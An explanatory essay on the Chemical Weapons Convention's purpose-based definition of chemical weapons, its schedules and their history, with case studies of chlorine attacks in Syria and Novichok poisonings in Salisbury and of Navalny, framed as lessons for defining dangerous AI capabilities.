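# Defining Dangerous AI Capabilities When Models Can Produce New Harmful Things: Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention

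## How the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon

Most of the world's states have renounced chemical weapons by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that dates from 1993 and came into force in 1997. Its members may never develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use such weapons, and they must destroy any they already hold. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the treaty, partly by inspecting chemical plants.

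The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion, although the phrase does not appear in the treaty. The drafters chose this approach because a list of banned poisons cannot name chemicals that have not been invented. If the treaty banned only listed chemicals, every new agent would be legal until diplomats added it, and a government could lawfully acquire a chemical weapon by developing a new agent.

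People who write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) face the same difficulty. A generative model produces new text, code, molecules or biological sequences instead of only classifying existing ones, so some of its output will not be on any existing list. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. A red line is an AI use, behaviour or ability that is to be banned outright. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Such tests often measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains from a model compared with the other resources available to them. Thresholds, red lines and evaluations all depend on a description of the harmful thing, which someone has to write before the thing exists. Diplomats have been trying to write such descriptions for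 poisons since the 1920s.

### Article II, clause by clause

The definition in Article II covers toxic chemicals and their precursors, munitions and devices designed to release them, and equipment designed for use with those munitions. Because it applies to these "together or separately", each is a chemical weapon on its own. A drum of nerve agent and the empty shells designed for it both count, even if they are in different countries.

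A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill people or animals, injure them permanently or disable them for a time through its "chemical action on life processes". The definition sets no minimum dose or potency, so household bleach and many medicines meet it, as does a substance that only puts people to sleep for an hour. The Harvard Sussex Program, a research group on chemical and biological weapons, defended that breadth in *CBW Criminalisation and Universal Jurisdiction* (OPCW Synthesis, 2001). It had seen signs of a plan to criminalise the use of biological weapons only where the user had "lethal intent", and it warned that such a rule would legitimise so-called non-lethal weapons. It argued that the right standard under both the chemical and the biological treaty was "hostile intent".

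It makes no difference either whether a poison comes from a plant, a factory or a reaction inside a shell in flight. The last case matters because some munitions carry two less dangerous chemicals that combine only after firing. The treaty covers these chemicals as precursors, which it defines as any reactants that take part at any stage, by whatever method, in producing a toxic chemical. This definition is also extremely broad, since most syntheses begin with ordinary industrial materials.

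Taken alone, then, these clauses would outlaw much of the chemical industry. The exception for permitted purposes does the sorting. There are four such purposes:

- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful uses;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, such as testing gas masks;
- military uses that do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare, such as fuels and lubricants;
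- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The Convention defines the purposes it allows and bans all others. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* points out that it never defines "chemical weapons purposes". Nobody therefore has to foresee each new hostile use, just as nobody has to foresee each new agent. The drawback is that the ban's scope depends heavily on the four short phrases that describe the allowed purposes, and a state that wants to do something dubious will try to fit it under one of them.

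Even when the purpose is permitted, the exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The US government's published analysis of the treaty, the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, treats this as a condition in addition to intent. It illustrates the limit on type with law enforcement, which is a permitted purpose but does not allow police to use nerve gas to recapture escaping prisoners. A laboratory would breach the limit on quantity if it claimed to be calibrating detectors but held enough agent to fill a few hundred shells. According to the same analysis, the drafters aimed to ban "all known and unknown, and future toxic chemicals" in amounts that no permitted purpose can justify.

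The core definition of a chemical weapon sets no figure for how much of a chemical is too much. Article II does set one in its definition of a chemical weapons production facility, which covers plants that make the most dangerous of the treaty's listed chemicals, or "any other chemical" that could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year. Plants with a capacity below one tonne are exempt. The drafters were therefore able to set a numerical threshold that applied even to unlisted chemicals, but they left the quantity that makes a chemical a weapon to judgement. In *The CWC Schedules*, a statement to the treaty's fifth review conference, Costanzi, Crowley and Dando asked the member states to set up a group to write guidelines on applying "types and quantities" in practice. This suggests that the working rules were still missing a quarter of a century after the treaty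 came into force.

The general purpose criterion applies to chemicals but not to hardware. A munition is a chemical weapon only if it is "specifically designed" to do harm by releasing toxic chemicals, and the US analysis reads the clause on associated equipment as covering only things with no other use. Ordinary artillery and aircraft are therefore outside the definition even though they can deliver gas. The drafters presumably relied on design for delivery systems because a purpose test for aircraft would have required states to declare and destroy entire air forces.

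### What the schedules do

The Convention also has three schedules of toxic chemicals and precursors, which identify the chemicals that members must declare and that inspectors routinely check. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The annex's guidelines for assigning chemicals to schedules weigh danger against ordinary commercial use.

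| | Risk to the treaty's aims | Main grounds for listing | Peaceful use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1 | High | Past use or development as a weapon, close kinship with a chemical already on Schedule 1, or a role as its last-step precursor | Little or none |
| Schedule 2 | Significant | Toxicity that could make it a weapon, or importance in making a Schedule 1 chemical | Exists, but not in large commercial quantities |
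| Schedule 3 | Some | Past production or use as a weapon, or importance in making chemicals on the other schedules | May be in large commercial quantities |

Chemicals on the treaty's three lists, or schedules, receive the closest scrutiny. In Britain, for instance, a site that expects to make more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in the coming year must file a declaration in advance, according to the national authority's guidance, UKNA's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). That declaration does not apply to unlisted chemicals. However, a separate part of the treaty's verification annex, in the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, covers "other chemical production facilities", so the rest of the industry still receives some oversight.

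The legal duty on governments is much wider than the reporting duty. *Article VI*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, obliges each member to make sure that toxic chemicals and precursors on its territory are used only for permitted purposes. This duty extends beyond the chemicals listed in the schedules, so in principle a government is responsible even for the misuse of a solvent anywhere in the country.

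Practice has been narrower than the definition. The US analysis predicted that most member states "will likely focus on the Schedules" when deciding what is a chemical weapon, even though the schedules do not decide it. Costanzi and colleagues, writing with later experience, similarly report that scheduled chemicals are the primary focus of OPCW inspectors and OPCW-designated laboratories, and that the schedules mostly reflect the weapons programmes of the twentieth century. Nobody disputes the breadth of the ban, but officials have to fill in forms, and a chemical's name and registry number are far easier to record than a purpose.

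Some entries in the schedules cover whole families of related chemicals, including members that no one has ever made, and Costanzi and colleagues want more entries of this kind. Such entries cover variations on a familiar agent, but not a poison from an unfamiliar family.

Changing the lists, or schedules, is easier than changing the treaty, though not quick. *Article XV*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out a procedure for each. An ordinary amendment needs a third of the members to support holding a special conference, a majority of all members to vote for it there with none against, and every state that voted in favour to ratify it. For a change to the schedules, the OPCW's Director-General has up to 60 days to evaluate the proposal, and the Executive Council, a body of 41 members, has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the Council favours the change and no state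 objects within another 90 days, it is approved and normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies the members. If any state objects, the matter goes to the full conference of member states.

An addition that nobody opposes can therefore take about a year. The members have changed the chemical lists only once, when they added the Novichok nerve agents and some other compounds to Schedule 1. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) dates those decisions to 27 November 2019, more than twenty years after the treaty came into force. This slowness matters less than it would if the schedules defined the ban, because the general purpose criterion makes a new agent illegal as a weapon even before it is listed. Until then, however, the agent is missing from the declarations.

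### From the arms trade to the purpose of a chemical

This arrangement predates the 1993 Convention. It came out of governments' repeated failed attempts, between the world wars, to control poison gas by controlling the materials used to make it.

An early attempt took place at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22. A subcommittee of experts reported that it was "impossible to restrict the manufacture of any particular gas or gases" because several war gases had growing peacetime uses. The American delegation overrode its own experts and secured an article against the use of gas in war, according to The Trench's history of the negotiations, *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. The treaty never came into force because France refused to ratify it over its submarine provisions.

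In May 1925 the League of Nations opened a conference in Geneva on the international arms trade. Theodore Burton, an American congressman, proposed that the new convention prohibit the export of poisonous gases "intended or designed for use in connection with operations of war". This wording already defined the prohibited gases by their purpose. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) describes how Burton saw that someone would have to distinguish gases for war from gases for industry, and passed that problem to the conference's military committee.

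The committee could not find it. Its rapporteur, the Italian general De Marinis, consulted chemists and physiologists and reported that the materials of chemical warfare were all "in everyday use in peace industries". Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) reproduces much of the record. A professor at the Collège de France had advised that making pharmaceuticals differed very little from making war poisons, and a professor in New York added that a chemical factory could switch to war production "almost overnight". Another objection was that an export ban would leave countries without a chemical industry unable to arm themselves against neighbours that had one. In the 1920s, many governments found this more worrying than the spread of gas.

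So the delegates gave up on restricting trade and prohibited use instead. The Geneva Protocol, signed on 17 June 1925, bans chemical and bacteriological warfare but not the development, production or stockpiling of the weapons. It bound its parties only towards one another, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind.

The disarmament conference of 1932–34 tried to close that gap by going back to the materials. The Trench (2015) traces the foundations of the general purpose criterion to an expert report of May 1932. That December, a committee of specialists from ten countries answered questions about how to forbid preparations for gas warfare. The League of Nations' *Reply to the Questionnaire Submitted by the Bureau to the Special Committee* (1932) contains its answers and clearly explains why lists fail. The committee named mustard gas as a substance with no known use except war, but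 thought a complete list of such substances would be very hard to draw up. Any list "would very soon require to be amended", partly because research with no military aim would discover new poisons. Chemists might also find a peaceful use for a poison already on the list, and the ban would then obstruct honest industry.

The questionnaire had also raised the alternative of leaving manufacture and stocks free and prohibiting only the intention to use chemicals for war. The specialists were asked what facts would reveal such an intention, and they were pessimistic. A government might support its chemical industry for the sake of fertiliser, and large stocks might result from a change of fashion in dyes or an outbreak of crop pests. An abnormal stock could, along with other facts, be "an indication of preparation for war", but it proved nothing by itself. The committee concluded that a prohibition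 on preparing for chemical warfare would be "not of much practical effect".

The negotiators went ahead anyway. On 16 March 1933, Britain submitted a complete draft of a disarmament treaty, the *Draft Convention Submitted by the United Kingdom Delegation* (League of Nations, 1933). The Foreign Secretary told Parliament that the conference had voted unanimously to use it as the basis for discussion (Hansard, 1933). According to The Trench's history, the criterion first appeared in full in the conference's draft treaty. The conference broke up in 1934 without adopting the draft.

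The idea returned in Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, reprinted in Pearson (2004), *Two Decades of Strengthening CBW Prohibitions*. It prohibits biological agents and toxins whenever their kind or amount has "no justification" for preventive medicine, protection or another peaceful purpose. In 1932, the specialists had treated an abnormal stock only as evidence of bad intent. Under the 1972 text, a stock that no peaceful purpose can justify is itself a breach, whatever its owner intends. That treaty has no schedules or verification provisions to support the criterion. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 kept the test of types and quantities, made intent an explicit part of the criterion, and added schedules and inspectors.

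### The same tonne in two places

Chlorine, for example, was used in the first big chemical attack of the First World War, in April 1915, and the OPCW classes it as a choking agent. Waterworks all over the world also use it to disinfect drinking water, and it is not on any of the Convention's schedules.

Suppose a waterworks holds one tonne of chlorine. Chlorine is a toxic chemical, so it is a weapon unless the exception applies. Water treatment is a peaceful purpose, and chlorine is a normal type of chemical to use for it. At a dose of two grams per cubic metre, a tonne treats 500,000 cubic metres of water. A town of 100,000 people, each using 200 litres a day, uses 20,000 cubic metres daily, so the tonne lasts 25 days. That is an ordinary amount to keep in stock, so the chlorine is not a chemical weapon.

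The same cylinders could instead be in an artillery depot, where the commander says they are for the garrison's drinking water, which is also a permitted purpose. But 500 soldiers using water at the same rate need about 200 grams of chlorine a day, so a tonne would last them more than thirteen years. The quantity does not fit the stated purpose, and an inspector can establish this without knowing what the commander intends. If the depot also holds shells with a cavity for liquefied gas, or an order to fill them, the claim about drinking water is no longer credible either. The shells are themselves chemical weapons, even when empty, although the guns next to them are not.

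The chlorine at the waterworks is chemically identical to the chlorine at the depot, so a laboratory could not tell samples from the two sites apart, and no amendment to the schedules would help it do so. The chlorine's legal status depends on who holds it and for what stated use, how the amount compares with that use, what equipment is nearby, and what the paperwork and orders show.

If the manager of the waterworks agrees to hand the cylinders over to a unit that means to fire chlorine at a village, they become chemical weapons while they are still in the yard, connected to the town's water supply. An inspector would see no difference that day. The types and quantities test is also strong only when the permitted purpose requires a known amount of the chemical. Anyone can calculate how much chlorine a town needs to treat its water, but there is no such figure for "research" or for "protection",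 since a state can always maintain that it has one more kind of mask to test.

### What it would mean for the criterion to work

People who praise or dismiss the general purpose criterion often judge it by different achievements. It could succeed at any of four things, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

The most basic criterion is legal coverage, meaning whether a new poison made for use as a weapon is already illegal or becomes illegal only after a committee meets. The text of Article II clearly makes it illegal at once. The Convention could still fail this criterion if a government could plausibly defend a weapon on the ground that its active chemical was unscheduled, or if member states wrote only the scheduled chemicals into their own criminal law.

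Whatever the definition covers, someone still has to notice an unfamiliar substance, identify it and connect it to a holder. That takes inspectors with a reason to look and laboratories that know what to look for, and both are organised largely around the schedules. Detection would succeed if investigators identified an unscheduled agent quickly enough for the finding to matter.

Members may also disagree about a state's purpose. The specialists of 1932 asked of a state's suspicious conduct, "how can it be proved that this is its real purpose?", and any criterion based on purpose raises the same question. Article IX of the Convention provides for consultation, fact-finding and inspections at the request of another member, but the states that weigh the results have allies and interests. In these disputes, the criterion works if those states reach a judgement that most of them accept, including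 when the accused state can cite a permitted purpose and keeps to that explanation.

It is hardest to judge whether the rule deters anyone, or at least leads to punishment. OPCW Synthesis observed in 2001 that the chemical and biological treaties are directed mainly at states and deal with individual responsibility only to a limited degree, although the chemical treaty requires each member to pass penal laws. Attacks that never happened are not recorded, so the evidence shows deterrence's failures more than its successes. Punishment is easier to check, because after a chemical attack one can ask whether anyone established who ordered it and what consequences they faced.

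## Chlorine in Syria: an everyday chemical used as a weapon

In August 2013, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed roughly 1,400 people in Ghouta, outside Damascus, according to Flatoff's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026). Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the next month, and by 2014 the OPCW had verified the destruction of the stockpile that Syria declared. But President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons, according to Koblentz's *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026). Most of the later attacks involved chlorine.

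Syria could give up its declared sarin without affecting civilian life, but not chlorine. In its report on an attack at Douma, the OPCW (2023) estimates that factories around the world make about 65 million tonnes of chlorine a year. Manufacturers use it to make paper, plastics, medicines and disinfectants, and suppliers sell it as a liquefied gas in pressurised cylinders. Because of these civilian uses, Syria could have a chlorine plant without hiding it or explaining why it had one.

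The attacks still clearly breached the Convention. Dropping chlorine on people is not a permitted purpose, so the general purpose criterion makes that chlorine a chemical weapon even though it is not on any schedule. The OPCW's Executive Council applied this criterion in July 2020, when it ordered Syria to declare its remaining chemical weapons. The order, reprinted in the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), covered "chlorine that is not intended for purposes not prohibited under the Convention". Syria therefore had to declare the chlorine it kept for attacks, but not the chlorine in its waterworks.

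Putting chlorine on a schedule would probably not have stopped Syria from using it. It would most likely have gone on Schedule 3, so large producers would have had to declare their output and inspectors would have had a reason to visit them. But a factory's annual output does not show where each cylinder went, and the Douma attack used only two. Sarin is on Schedule 1, under the strictest controls in the treaty, and Assad's air force was still using it in 2017, three years after everything Syria had declared was destroyed. Since the government lied about sarin, it would very likely have lied about chlorine too.

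### Who investigated

For most of the war, the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission established whether a chemical attack had happened, and a separate body established who was responsible. In May 2018, for instance, the mission reported that someone had probably used chlorine in the town of Saraqib that February, but it had no mandate to say who, as Bellingcat's *What the OPCW-FFM Report on the Saraqib Chlorine Attack Tells Us* (2018) explains.

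The Joint Investigative Mechanism, a joint body of the OPCW and the United Nations, was at first responsible for identifying who had used chemical weapons. Its mandate ended in November 2017, and in June 2018 the Convention's members set up a replacement inside the OPCW, the Investigation and Identification Team. The team cannot convict a person or make a final finding that a state has broken the treaty. It works to a standard of "reasonable grounds", which is usual for international inquiries and lower than the standard in a criminal trial. It passes its evidence to a separate UN mechanism that prepares case files for prosecutors.

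### Douma, 7 April 2018

Government forces had besieged eastern Ghouta since April 2013. By April 2018, Douma was the last part of it that the opposition still held, and talks on its surrender broke down on 6 April.

The attribution team concluded that on the following evening at least one Syrian air force helicopter, under the control of an elite unit called the Tiger Forces, took off from Dumayr airbase and dropped two yellow cylinders on residential buildings. One ruptured on the roof of a three-storey block. The chlorine spread down through the building and killed 43 people the team could name, 19 of them children, according to an OPCW summary (2023). The other broke through the roof of an empty building and leaked slowly, mildly affecting the first people to arrive. A few hours later the armed group that held Douma negotiated its surrender.

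Chlorine gas reacts with its surroundings and disappears within hours. The Fact-Finding Mission did not reach the two buildings until 14 and 18 days after the attack, so chemists had to look for compounds the gas had formed in concrete, wood, cloth and paint. In both buildings, including the room under the cylinder in the first, they found a heavily chlorinated compound that forms only when chlorine gas is highly concentrated. A sample from across the street contained only lightly chlorinated relatives of the compound, and a control sample from 20 metres away contained no reportable amount of any of them. One laboratory exposed pieces of the wood to chlorine again to see how much unreacted material remained in each. The results indicated that wood near the floor had received more gas than wood two metres up, as expected of a gas heavier than air.

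The OPCW team also collected 66 witness statements, had specialists check the data embedded in videos and photographs, and commissioned models of how the gas spread through the building. To test whether the cylinders had fallen from an aircraft, it had experts simulate almost 80,000 trajectories and paid two outside institutions to run drop trials.

Syria and Russia maintained that armed groups and the White Helmets, a civil defence organisation, had staged the attack with Western support. They said these groups fabricated videos, brought in the bodies of people killed elsewhere, placed the cylinders by hand and spread bleach or pesticide to imitate chlorine. In an engineering assessment leaked in 2019, OPCW inspector Ian Henderson also argued that someone had probably placed the cylinders by hand. Syria had also accused rebels of producing chemical weapons at two sites. Inspectors visited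 both and found "no indication" of this, according to *OPCW finds possible use of chlorine, no evidence of sarin, in Douma* (2018).

The chemical evidence makes the bleach and the pesticide unlikely explanations. The scientific literature has no case of bleach producing the heavily chlorinated compound. Some wood preservatives contain it, but only as an impurity, and none of the relevant samples contained those preservatives' main ingredient. Conifer wood from both buildings also contained two compounds that no single chemical except chlorine gas produces together. No one had published that signature before the attack, so a forger would have had to fake evidence that chemists did not yet know to look for.

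Chemical analysis cannot show who released the gas, so the team relied on the trajectories, the damage to the buildings, witnesses and the military situation. Aircraft matter a great deal to the attribution because the government had them and no armed group in Syria did, as Arms Control Today's *OPCW Says Chlorine Used in Syria Attack* points out. The two governments also argued that a chemical attack would have been militarily and politically futile. The surrender the next morning counts against this, because people with knowledge of the talks told the team that the attack's effect on civilians, together with threats of further shelling, had played a key role in the decision.

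The evidence has gaps. The Fact-Finding Mission noted signs of tampering at the scene, and Russian military police were guarding both buildings when it arrived. The attribution team never entered Douma because Syria refused it access. In 2018 Syria had told the OPCW that it was keeping the cylinders in a secure place for its own investigation, but in July 2021 it announced their destruction. It is therefore hard to give much weight to Syria's doubts about missing evidence. When the team asked Russia for evidence, Russia replied that the OPCW's member states had exceeded their powers in creating the team, and sent nothing further.

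Dropping chlorine cylinders from helicopters onto blocks of flats serves no peaceful purpose such as disinfecting water, so proof of the drop was also proof of the purpose, even without a written order. The dispute was therefore about facts. In the objections that the team recorded, neither Syria nor Russia challenged the legal definition by claiming that chlorine was lawful because no schedule lists it.

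However, most of this proof, including the hole in the roof and the traces in the wood, did not exist until the attack had killed people. If an inspector had found the same two cylinders at the airbase that morning, the types and quantities test would have given the inspector grounds to ask about them, but an officer could have answered that the cylinders were for the base's water supply.

### Counting the attacks

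Official investigators examined only some of the reported attacks. The fullest count is in *Nowhere to Hide* (2019), from the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank in Berlin. The institute's researchers gathered reports going back to 2012, reviewed the available information on each, and sorted those they accepted into three grades of confidence, the lowest being "credibly substantiated". *Nowhere to Hide* counted at least 336 attacks and attributed about 98 percent of them to Assad's government and the rest to the Islamic State group. The researchers set aside another 162 reports, according to Gizmodo's *More Than 300 Chemical Weapons Attacks in Syria*.

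Chlorine was used in about 300 of the 336 attacks (89 percent, a figure The New Arab also reported). By May 2020, GPPi had raised the total slightly, accepting 349 of 519 reported attacks.

Outside researchers made these estimates from reports out of a war zone, and there is much less evidence for an attack in the lowest grade than for the one at Douma. The count could also be too low. WGBH's *More Than 300 Chemical Attacks Launched During Syrian Civil War, Study Says* (2019) reported that the researchers suspected the real number was "significantly higher". They relied partly on patterns to decide who was responsible. In the north-west and around Aleppo, 91 percent of attacks involved air-dropped munitions of the barrel-bomb type, and the researchers could compare those attacks with the known movements of Syrian helicopters.

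About 90 percent of the confirmed attacks came after August 2013, when Syria was either about to join the Convention or already a member. Membership led to the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile but did not stop the attacks.

### Suspension

The quickest response to the Douma attack came from outside the treaty. On 14 April 2018, a week before inspectors entered the first building, the United States, Britain and France launched airstrikes on Syrian sites. The OPCW did not name the Syrian air force as the perpetrator until January 2023, almost five years after the attack.

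By then the Convention's members had already penalised Syria over earlier attacks. In April 2020 the attribution team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in one week of March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine, which it dropped on a hospital. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind those attacks and its remaining chemical weapons, and to resolve the gaps in its original declaration. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the full conference of members suspended its rights to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office in the organisation.

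The suspension was a mild penalty for gassing a hospital. Syria remained a member with all its obligations, and its diplomats could still attend meetings and submit documents, as Abdulghany notes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the suspension "largely symbolic", though it adds that the vote sent Syria a political signal. Assad still did not cooperate. In October 2025 the Council referred to "more than 11 years of obstruction" by his government (OPCW, *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons*, 2025).

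### The hidden weapons and the return of Syria's vote

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 sites connected with chemical weapons. The OPCW had information pointing to more than 100 others, and its teams began visiting them in March 2025.

In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets and thousands of pages of documents at sites in the coastal and central regions. SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, reported that the finds included more than 70 munitions and ingredients for sarin. Some of the bombs matched those used in the Ltamenah attacks, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, and the United Nations reported rockets of the type that struck Ghouta in 2013. Assad's government had hidden these weapons from the OPCW for more than a decade.

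Syria corrected its declaration in June, adding a production facility, two storage sites and hidden munitions. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions whose destruction it had verified since 2014, according to Xinhua's *وزير خارجية سوريا يعلن تدمير 42 قنبلة جوية كيميائية خلال أغسطس الماضي* (2026). The finds confirmed what inspectors had suspected for years, but inspectors reached the weapons only after a change of government.

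Syria recovered its rights on 9 July 2026, before it had met the conditions for their return. The 2021 decision required it first to complete every measure that the Council had demanded, and in late June, 19 of the 26 questions about its original declaration were still open. But in November 2025 the members had authorised the Council to restore the rights sooner, "taking into account any progress made". They specified in the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) that the decision set no precedent. Qatar proposed the restoration, 66 other states co-sponsored it, and the Council adopted it by consensus. A day earlier, Washington had announced that it would take Syria off its list of state sponsors of terrorism, Newsday reported.

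There was a good case for this leniency, since the new government was opening sites that its predecessor had concealed. But other governments imposed and removed the penalty according to what they wanted at the time, and they set aside the written conditions when they changed their minds. The decision does not affect individual criminal responsibility. Syria's representative to the OPCW said that 18 suspects, including major generals, were in detention.

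Much of the search is still to be done. In the Aleppo area, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site known to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. According to Abdulghany, the OPCW's Director-General estimated that the work would need about 12.3 million euros in additional funds for 2027. Koblentz reported in October 2026 that the United States had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

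## Novichok agents and epibatidine: poisonings with chemicals on no schedule

Unlike chlorine, which is missing from the schedules because so many people use it, the nerve agents known as Novichoks were missing because the governments that knew about them kept quiet. The name, Russian for "newcomer", covers several families of agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), Western governments knew of the programme by the 1990s but did not try to bring the agents into the treaty negotiations. They feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing other countries' attention to a new class of nerve agent. When the Convention opened for signature in 1993, Schedule 1 therefore covered older agents such as sarin but no Novichoks.

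Both reasons made sense in 1993 but became weaker with time. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the Soviet programme, revealed many details of it in the early 1990s, and Russia charged him with disclosing state secrets (national statement circulated by the OPCW, 2021). In 2009 he published the agents' chemical structures in a book. Silence could no longer keep the structures secret, yet no government proposed listing the agents for another nine years. The OPCW's scientific advisers told the treaty's 2013 review conference that they had too little information to comment on whether Novichoks existed. Secrecy explains the original omission well, but inertia and reluctance to quarrel with Russia probably explain more of the later delay.

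### Salisbury, March 2018

On 4 March 2018, an attack in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent who had defected to Britain, along with his daughter and two police officers. All four survived. In late June, Charlie Rowley and Dawn Sturgess, a couple in nearby Amesbury, found a discarded perfume bottle containing a Novichok. Sturgess died after spraying it on her wrists.

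Eight days after the attack on Skripal, Britain told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia was probably implicated, "whether by failure to control its own materials or by design". The quotation comes from *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, a study by Kelle, a former OPCW policy officer. Russia called the accusation unfounded, and it has always denied researching or producing the agents. It suggested that Britain use the treaty's procedure for asking another member for clarification, but Britain asked the OPCW for technical help instead. An OPCW team collected its own samples from the victims and the surroundings, and by 12 April several designated laboratories had confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical.

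In its published summary, the OPCW called the substance a toxic chemical and did not use the word Novichok. Kelle points out that the word appears neither in the treaty's annex nor in the OPCW's handbook of declarable chemicals. It comes from scientific papers and some governments' statements. This caution did not weaken the legal case, because poisoning a man in his home town is not a permitted purpose. Under the general purpose criterion, the agent was a chemical weapon from the moment somebody made it for that use, whatever it was called.

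Britain responded mostly with diplomatic measures and criminal charges. Britain and its allies expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats whom they suspected of spying, and British prosecutors charged two Russian intelligence officers. In December 2025, more than seven years after Sturgess died, a public inquiry concluded that Russia was responsible for her death, as Britain's ambassador, Rampling, recalled in *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*.

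### From the attack to the list: 826 days

The attack also led to the 2019 change to the schedules. The dates below come from Costanzi and Koblentz and from the OPCW's record of the decisions.

| Date | Step | Days since the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 March 2018 | Attack in Salisbury | 0 |
| 25 October 2018 | Canada, the Netherlands and the United States propose new entries | 235 |
| 30 November 2018 | Russia submits a rival proposal | 271 |
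| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends the three countries' proposal | 316 |
| 25 February 2019 | The Council does not recommend Russia's proposal | 358 |
| 27 November 2019 | The conference of all members adopts both, after Russia trims its own | 633 |
| 7 June 2020 | The new entries take effect | 826 |

The three Western countries proposed two large families of Novichoks, one of which reportedly included the Salisbury agent. Russia's proposal had five parts. Two covered the same families more narrowly. Although Russia denied that the Novichok programme had ever existed, the third part named one more Novichok, which Mirzayanov had described in his book. The fourth covered two families of carbamates, nerve agents chemically unrelated to the Novichoks, which the United States had studied during the Cold War but never made into weapons. The fifth covered a group of chemicals that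 some authors had suggested as alternative structures for the Novichoks.

Members disagreed about whether the chemicals in the fifth part of the Russian package met the treaty's guidelines for Schedule 1, so the Council did not recommend the package. In April 2019 Russia objected to the Western proposal, which sent both proposals to the full conference. Russia then offered to merge them into a compromise, but the three Western sponsors insisted on separate votes. The OPCW's technical staff had also found that the fifth part did not qualify, so Russia dropped it in September. The conference adopted everything else by consensus.

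Kelle calls the agreement a "temporary island of cooperation", and it seems remarkable that Russia and its accusers reached it. Their rivalry also improved the result, because the schedules gained the carbamates and the extra Novichok, which the Western proposal had left out.

Russia's objection delayed the listing by roughly eight months. If no state had objected, the Council's January 2019 recommendation would have become final that April and taken effect around October. But 235 days had already passed between the attack and the first proposal, and the treaty's waiting period added another six months. Even if every government had cooperated, the listing would have taken well over a year from the attack. Counting from 1993, the agents were missing from the schedules for 27 years.

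Members did not have to declare a facility for the newly listed agents if they had dismantled it by the time the entries took effect. Former Soviet scientists have said that chemists first developed the Novichoks at a research centre in Shikhany. In April 2018, a month after Britain accused it, Russia announced that it would demolish the centre. Costanzi and Koblentz noted that if Russia finished the demolition by June 2020, it would never have to declare the centre under the new rules.

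### Navalny, August 2020: a relative outside the new entries

The new entries had been in force for 74 days when the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight over Russia on 20 August 2020. In a later statement, the German diplomat Nikolaus J. Korczynski (2026) credited his survival to the flight crew, Russian emergency doctors and specialists at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Within two weeks of the poisoning, Germany announced that the poison was a Novichok. That October, the United Kingdom (2020) told the Executive Council that French, Swedish and OPCW analyses agreed.

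According to the OPCW's public summary, however, this Novichok was not in the treaty's annex, though it was similar in structure to chemicals in two of the new entries. The members had spent more than two years getting the Novichoks onto Schedule 1, but they had missed this related agent, which was the next to be found in a victim's blood.

We don't know whether the poisoners chose the compound for that reason, and they may have just used what they had. Either way, the compound's absence from the schedules gave them no legal cover. On 3 September 2020, before the OPCW had analysed any samples, its Director-General, Fernando Arias, stated that poisoning an individual with "a nerve agent" counts as using a chemical weapon, according to The Moscow Times' *Chemical Arms Watchdog Voices Grave Concern Over Navalny Case* (2020). His statement did not depend on which agent was used or whether it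 was on a schedule.

The criterion was less help in getting answers from Russia. In a statement that the OPCW (2021) circulated, Russia described the affair as a "provocation that was carefully planned" outside its borders and complained that the OPCW had rejected its terms for a technical visit. Quinn (2021) reported in *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny* that a group of 45 states formally asked Russia in October 2021 what it had done to investigate and gave it 10 days to reply. Navalny was by then in prison, having flown home in January 2021. No Russian court has tried anyone for the poisoning.

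### Would listing whole families have helped?

Four months before Navalny fell ill, Costanzi and Koblentz warned that one of the four new entries named only a single compound, which left "dangerous loopholes" for anyone who developed close relatives of it. They recommended widening that entry to the compound's whole family, adding another Novichok family that Mirzayanov had described, and surveying the many known carbamates that the new carbamate entry did not cover. Either of the first two changes might well have covered the 2020 agent, but outsiders cannot check because the OPCW's summary did not name the compound.

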